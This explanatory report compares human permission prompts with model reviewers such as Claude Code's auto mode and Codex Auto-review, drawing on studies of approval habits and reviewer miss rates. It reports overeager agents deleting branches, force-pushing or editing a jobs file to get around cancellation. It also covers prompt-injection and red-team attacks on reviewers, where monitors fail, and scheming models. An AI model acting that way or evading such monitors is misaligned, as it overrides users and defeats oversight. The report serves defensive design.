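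Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how often people notice a bad request. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

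143 testers (13.6%) refused, so the miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer lets through, was 86.4%. In real use, a perfectly enforced gate would have let the other 910 commands run, each with a valid approval on record. A second model that reviewed the same commands blocked 89% of them.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This decline is weaker evidence than the overall figure because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared, and people who click through quickly may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

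The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they weren't working on their own projects, and they may not have known what was normal in an unfamiliar one. A developer whose own files were at risk might catch more. But people often pay closer attention when they know they are being evaluated, and a real attacker would try to make the command look harmless.

Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, because it published the study to justify replacing the prompts with automatic review as the default in Claude Code. It could easily have chosen a setting in which prompts do badly, even without meaning to. The 13.6% figure may still be right for these testers, but it is a poor estimate for a supervisor who reviews ten refunds a day.

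### What users approve in practice

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that rate alone doesn't show whether they review them carefully. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, and if one in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. To judge the reviewers, someone has to know which requests they should have refused.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but users also have more reasons to reject a plan. They might turn one down because it is clumsy or misses part of the task, even if they have no concern about safety.

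Users' settings show more clearly that the prompts annoy people. In Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Some users have also written rules that allow any Python program to run, which in practice permits almost any command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that automatic approval by users contributed to 80 of them. An operator who wants every large refund reviewed therefore has to stop supervisors from switching the gate off.

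### Habituation and automation bias

Researchers described both likely causes long before AI agents existed. People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, and this habituation would explain why Anthropic's testers did worse later in their sessions. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without looking for independent evidence, could explain why most of them missed the command even early on.

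*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of the older research. A 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell found that people accept consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. A 2012 study of Android phones found that few users paid attention to the permission screens or understood them.

Programmers report similar habits with agents. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests. 47.7% said they read them carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

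Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make developers review agents' actions closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The share was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43% among those who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. The answers are self-reported, and developers may well overstate how careful they are.

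In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of these overreaching actions.

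Some of those approvals probably weren't mistakes. Of the 34 people, 30 approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 7 approved a public post saying the user was travelling. People also disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An organisation that wants consistent decisions has to tell its supervisors what to refuse.

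Reviewers often don't realise that they have missed something. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. The programmers fixed the fault in 28 of the 71 tasks where faulty code passed the automatic checks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were reviewing finished work, which gives people more to examine and more time than a permission prompt does.

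A visible failure made them more alert, but perhaps not for long. They fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but a supervisor who has just caught a fraud may likewise be careful for only the next few requests.

People do even worse when the agent is misleading them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants worked with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the deception.

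These experiments may overstate how well reviewers catch bad requests, because bad requests are so common in them. They made up 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's study and half of the requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, described below. Anthropic's study had only one per session, and people missed them far more often. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that rarity was the cause. But in a shop where one large refund in several hundred is fraudulent, supervisors would get much more practice approving refunds than refusing them.

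### Asking less often

The obvious remedy is to ask people about fewer things. *Oversight Has a Capacity* argues that a reviewer's attention is limited, and that each request about a harmless action uses up some of the attention needed for a dangerous one. A reviewer who has already approved three hundred requests probably won't read the next. The decline in Anthropic's study fits this argument.

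In Yan's experiment, a second group of participants first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. But people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Across all seven actions, with the rules included, they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group with no rules. They also approved 24 of 56 actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. A third group was asked about only the ten actions that a model had picked out, and approved 46.1% of the overreaching ones.

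Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so reducing the number of requests could still help people who work with an agent all day. It is reasonable to expect this benefit, and some indirect evidence supports it, but none of these studies compared reviewers who received few requests with reviewers who received many over a long session.

Raising the shop's threshold from 500 to 1,000 dollars would give supervisors fewer requests, but it would also let through every fraudulent refund between those amounts. A better way to reduce requests is to have code settle the cases that don't need judgement, for example by refusing any refund larger than the original price.

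### What the screen shows

Hossain and colleagues tested the design of the approval request. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Planted text then leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`, and the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

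They assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the screen, 20 to each, and every volunteer decided on six harmful and six harmless requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
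| The arguments, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen included a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The statement didn't cover whether this broke the user's instruction. In the design, a monitor produces such statements from its own record of the agent's calls and of which files were made from which others, never from the agent's account of what it did.

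Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. It is uncertain whether stating the consequence helped further. After adjustment, the screen that stated it had 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals than the screen before it, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Stating the consequence didn't help when the harm depended on several steps in sequence, as people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen.

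The experiment supports showing the exact arguments, but it didn't compare a description written by code with one that a model had written to mislead. The main reason to have code write the description is still security, because a fraudster's text can influence anything the model writes. The volunteers also saw no false consequence statements, and Hossain and colleagues say that tests are needed to find out whether people would catch them.

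Exact arguments aren't always informative, since a command that runs a script doesn't show what the script does. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. For a refund, the code can make the prompt more informative by looking up the facts a supervisor would want, such as the price paid, the customer's earlier refunds and any recall of the product.

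A clearer display can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. An operator should therefore measure whether a new screen improves decisions, since supervisors may like one that doesn't.

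### Reviewing plans and irreversible steps

Operators can also ask people to approve a whole plan, or only the steps that can't be undone. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends previewing plans and confirming irreversible steps, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions both. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

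The evidence on plans is mixed. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on everyday tasks such as booking flights and making payments. Taking part in planning and execution helped people fix poor plans and mistakes. But some people trusted the agent when it was wrong because its plan looked plausible, and in some tasks people's changes made the plan worse. The study dates from early 2025, and a current agent would probably write more convincing plans, both good and bad.

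In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested checkpoints in the middle of a task, placed where checking should take less time than redoing the work later. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred these checkpoints to checking only at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The experiment was about ordinary errors and efficiency, so it doesn't show whether checkpoints help people stop dangerous actions.

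Approving a plan also doesn't replace the gate's check on the refund call itself.

None of these studies tested whether people refuse dangerous actions more often when they are asked only about irreversible ones, so limiting requests this way remains a recommendation. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show what they catch.

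The EU's AI Act will require some attention to these problems. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act's duties for these systems were postponed in 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

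### An enforced gate with a careless reviewer

The evidence shows that an enforced gate is not enough by itself. If the shop's supervisors did as badly as Anthropic's testers, they would approve 86 of every 100 fraudulent refunds that reached them. They may do much better, and the shop can find out by occasionally sending them a fake refund claim, which the payment service would not pay even if they approved it.

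The gate should stay in code rather than move back into the model's instructions, even if reviewers are careless. A supervisor who skims the requests that code sends will also skim those the model sends, and the model may not send the one that matters. Code must also enforce the supervisor's refusals. The 143 testers who refused the dangerous command would have stopped it in real use only if the harness enforced their answer.

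## Using a second model as the reviewer

In Anthropic's tester study, a reviewing model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people refused 13.6%. An operator could therefore have a second model, instead of a person, answer the gate's requests, as in Claude Code's auto mode.

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and began making it the default for individual and team subscribers in August.

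### How auto mode handles an action

Suppose a programmer at the shop asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a program in which people prepare changes. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks the ones that match a pattern, and outputs a command to delete them. The programmer may have meant only the branches on one computer. Anthropic has a similar case in its log of internal incidents. In auto mode, the harness handles the command in this order:

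1. It applies the deny, ask and allow rules that the user or the company has written. It ignores very broad allow rules, such as one for every Python command, because they would let dangerous commands skip the reviewer.
2. If no rule matches, it allows most actions that only read, and most edits to files in the project folder. Anthropic exempts these edits because reviewing them would slow down routine coding, and because programmers can inspect them later with version control, software that keeps a project's earlier versions.
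3. It sends almost everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to the reviewer. A fast filter answers with a single token, yes or no, and has instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, the model receives the same text again, with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding.
5. If the model still objects, the harness blocks the action and tells the agent to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking a person.

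The branch deletion should fail at step 4, because the request was vague and the deletion is hard to undo.

In March, the harness ended an unattended run that reached the limit on blocked actions, because there was nobody to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the harness now refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

The slower look runs only on actions that the filter has flagged, so it can reduce false alarms but can't catch anything the filter missed. It also releases some dangerous actions that the filter had stopped. Anthropic measured both effects in March:

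| Test set | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to overeager agents, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed.

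Even a reviewer with a 0.4% false-alarm rate can block more harmless actions than dangerous ones. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, a reviewer with these error rates would block about 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. Anthropic says a false alarm usually leads to a single retry, because the agent can carry on after a block.

### What the reviewer reads

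The harness hides the agent's own prose from Claude Code's reviewer so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action, for example by claiming that the user implicitly agreed. It also hides tool results, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. Anthropic argues that the reviewer rarely needs those results, since an action such as uploading passwords to an unknown address goes against the user's wishes whatever prompted it.

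Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer other inputs. When the reviewer also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on the overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The missing results limit what the reviewer can check. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked the ID up or made it up. Anthropic has since restored a few facts that the harness can gather itself, so the agent can't slant them. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, the harness checks whether there are any and passes the answer to the reviewer.

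The acting agent still reads the planted text, so a separate scanner checks tool results and adds a warning if something looks like an attack. To succeed, an attacker has to get past the scanner, mislead the agent, and make it request an action the reviewer classifies as consistent with what the user wanted.

When the main agent delegates a task, the subagent receives the instructions as though they came from the user. A reviewer that saw only the subagent's conversation would treat everything the main agent asked for as authorised by the user. The harness therefore has the reviewer check the task before the subagent starts.

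OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar feature. When the agent wants to do something outside its sandbox, a second model answers the request instead of the user. The limits of the sandbox stay the same, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

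Codex's reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's. It reads the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, though not its hidden reasoning, and it can open files. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a project's tests, where Codex's reviewer can read the test script before deciding. Claude Code's reviewer can't do that, but it can judge a script the agent wrote earlier in the session, because the text is then in the tool calls.

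The extra information lets Codex's reviewer check more facts, but it also gives a persuasive agent or a planted instruction a way to influence the verdict. The published results don't show which design is better, because the two companies tested their reviewers on different cases.

### How the reviewers did in tests

The tester study also found that people tended to miss the same dangerous commands as the model. By Anthropic's count, the model missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people had refused only 6 of those, compared with about 16 if their errors had been unrelated. Having people review the commands the model approved would therefore have cut the misses only from 116 to 110.

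Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% included a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so different kinds of work may explain part of the gap. Both figures also depend on a model's grading of the harm.

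Apollo Research, an AI safety company, looked for ways to defeat the reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These rates include attacks Anthropic had seen. On a separate set that Anthropic hadn't seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

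At Anthropic's request, Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt-injection attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But without auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so there were almost no successful attacks for the reviewer to stop. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review. Some of that drop may be due to the sandbox, which full access switches off. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon after the test.

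Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's own tests, which used synthetic cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of injected attempts to run an attacker's code, expose secrets or upload data. The refusal rate for injected attempts drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. They say this is mostly because the reviewer rated the extra cases as too minor to block.

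### Mistaking one consent for another

Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its reviewer had let through and found that the reviewer had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program), and the agent might then force-push, which overwrites the project's recorded history. The request is related to the force-push but doesn't authorise it. The reviewer can also treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Acting agents stretch consent in the same way, so the reviewer is weak at catching the errors it is most needed for.

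Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change outweighed the benefits. Its current documentation sets a strict standard, though a model still has to apply it. To clear a block, the user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" isn't enough without the branch name.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode for this weakness. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, delete old files or branches, or restart services. In one, the user asks the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", and the list of jobs includes similar ones that the agent must leave alone. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with simulated commands, and a model labeled each action by comparing it with a fixed list of permitted targets. A person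 checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44.

The agent attempted 142 unauthorised actions, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81.0%). It allowed 51 of these without review because they were edits to files in the project folder. For example, when the agent couldn't find the proper command for cancelling a job, it could delete the job's entry from `jobs.json` instead. The test partly created this route by keeping its records in the project folder and sometimes making the normal command hard to find. But some real projects also keep important settings in the project folder, and their operators would need a rule that protects those files.

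The reviewer also did badly on the actions it received, letting through 64 of 91 unauthorised ones (70.3%) and blocking 22 of 69 permitted ones (31.9%). Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely from 29.7% with no permission checks to only 32.8%.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figures with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested one model in April, and the reviewer has changed since. But the results show that a reviewer's miss rate depends heavily on the requests it receives. The results also show a drawback of hiding tool results, since a reviewer that can't read the list of jobs has trouble telling whose job the agent is cancelling.

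*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a different experiment, which supplied all the evidence and changed only the permission. Each of its 50 scenarios had one fixed action that was lawful in two versions and forbidden in two. A refund, for instance, might be lawful while an employee has delegated authority to issue it and forbidden once someone has revoked that authority. A reviewer that always approved refunds, or always blocked them, would get half of the refund cases wrong.

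They tested eight reviewers on 160 of these cases. Two, including GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI model for applying written policies, got every case right. A third, which judges whether content is safe rather than whether someone has permission, approved 72 of the 80 forbidden actions.

The perfect scores didn't all carry over to other requests. On 1,215 requests from public examples of formal access rules, Safeguard was right 84.2% of the time and wrongly refused 174 of the 767 requests that the rules allowed. The open model Qwen3.5-27B, which had also scored perfectly, was right 99.1% of the time. The reference answers came from the ordinary programs that interpret those rules, so code answers this kind of question exactly. A model is useful as a reviewer mainly where nobody has managed to write the policy as formal rules.

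Jing and colleagues also tried requiring two reviewers to agree. Qwen3.5-27B had wrongly approved one request. Adding Safeguard removed that error but vetoed 171 lawful requests that Qwen had approved.

Some reviewers seemed careful because they failed to give usable answers. With one answer format, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B executed none of the 80 forbidden actions, but 58 of them were stopped only for that reason. It also completed just 10 of the 80 lawful actions. Forcing its output into a valid format raised that to 71, still with no forbidden actions executed. A gate that fails closed can hide a faulty reviewer, so an operator should count missing verdicts separately from refusals.

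### The case for judgement and the case for rules

Supporters of model review argue that a fixed rule can't determine whether the user wanted a branch deleted. The rule can require a person's approval, but people often approve without reading.

Frequent prompts also lead users to weaken the gate. In June 2026, by Anthropic's count, 48% of Claude Code's active command-line users had a rule that allowed all or nearly all shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same problem at OpenAI, and say that manual approval mode would stop for a person about 200 times as often as Auto-review. Without a model reviewer, many of these users would probably have no effective review.

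The case for rules is that people can analyse a short check in code completely, but nobody can guarantee a maximum error rate for a model reviewer. Auto mode's reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study and 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it judged in AmPermBench. An operator can't know in advance which of these rates next week's work will be closer to, and an attacker will try to push it toward the higher one.

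Both companies accept this limit. Anthropic says classifiers affect what an agent tends to do, but hard limits have to come from the environment it runs in. Trębacz and colleagues found requests that misled Auto-review, and they don't expect this kind of system to give firm guarantees. They also say it isn't a defence against a scheming model (one that hides its aims), which could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox.

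The reviewer may also share the acting model's errors. In March, Anthropic's reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model that Ji and colleagues used as the agent. If one copy reads "clean up" too broadly, another may agree with it. OpenAI argues for a separate reviewer because the acting agent has a task to finish, so it tends to treat the gate as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to judge the request. That removes one source of shared error, but the two models still understand English in similar ways.

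The evidence on shared errors is limited. Anthropic's 17% miss rate already reflects any errors the reviewer shares with the acting model, because it was measured on mistakes Claude really made. The reviewer missed a smaller share of the synthetic leaks, which fits the idea that a model finds its own kind of mistake harder to spot. But leaks may also be easier to recognise than the kinds of action in the other set. A fair test would give the same real mistakes to reviewers from several developers.

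### Letting fixed rules overrule the reviewer

Current products combine fixed rules with a model reviewer. In Claude Code, a deny rule takes effect before the reviewer receives the action, so a persuasive request can't overturn it. An ask rule still sends the action to a person. If the reviewer gives no verdict, the harness refuses the action.

Users can also state a limit in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", and the reviewer will treat it as a reason to block. But the reviewer rereads that message at each check, so the limit is lost if compaction removes the message, as seems to have happened to Summer Yue's instruction. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to add a deny rule.

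Auto mode also has "hard denies", which are categories of action, such as sending secrets outside the company, that Anthropic says the reviewer should never approve, even if the user asks. They can still fail, because the reviewer has to recognise that an action belongs to the category. A deny rule doesn't depend on that judgement, though it may miss the same command written another way.

Codex relies on the sandbox as its fixed layer. After a refusal, a user can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse it again. Codex stops the current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. For developers building cybersecurity agents, OpenAI recommends giving a separate reviewer the exact action and only the context it needs, and sending ambiguous or high-risk actions to a person. It also recommends independent limits on files,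 networks and accounts. Developers who build agents with its toolkit have to add the review themselves, because Auto-review isn't included automatically.

How much a reviewer's mistakes matter depends on whether it replaces a person or adds another check. In auto mode it mostly replaces a person, so an action that would have waited for the user can now run on the model's approval alone. The shop could use a reviewer more cautiously by keeping the 500-dollar rule in code and using the reviewer only to add suspicious smaller claims to the supervisor's queue. If the reviewer missed a fraudulent 480-dollar claim, the shop would be no worse off than without a reviewer, and the reviewer could not release a 740-dollar refund by mistake.
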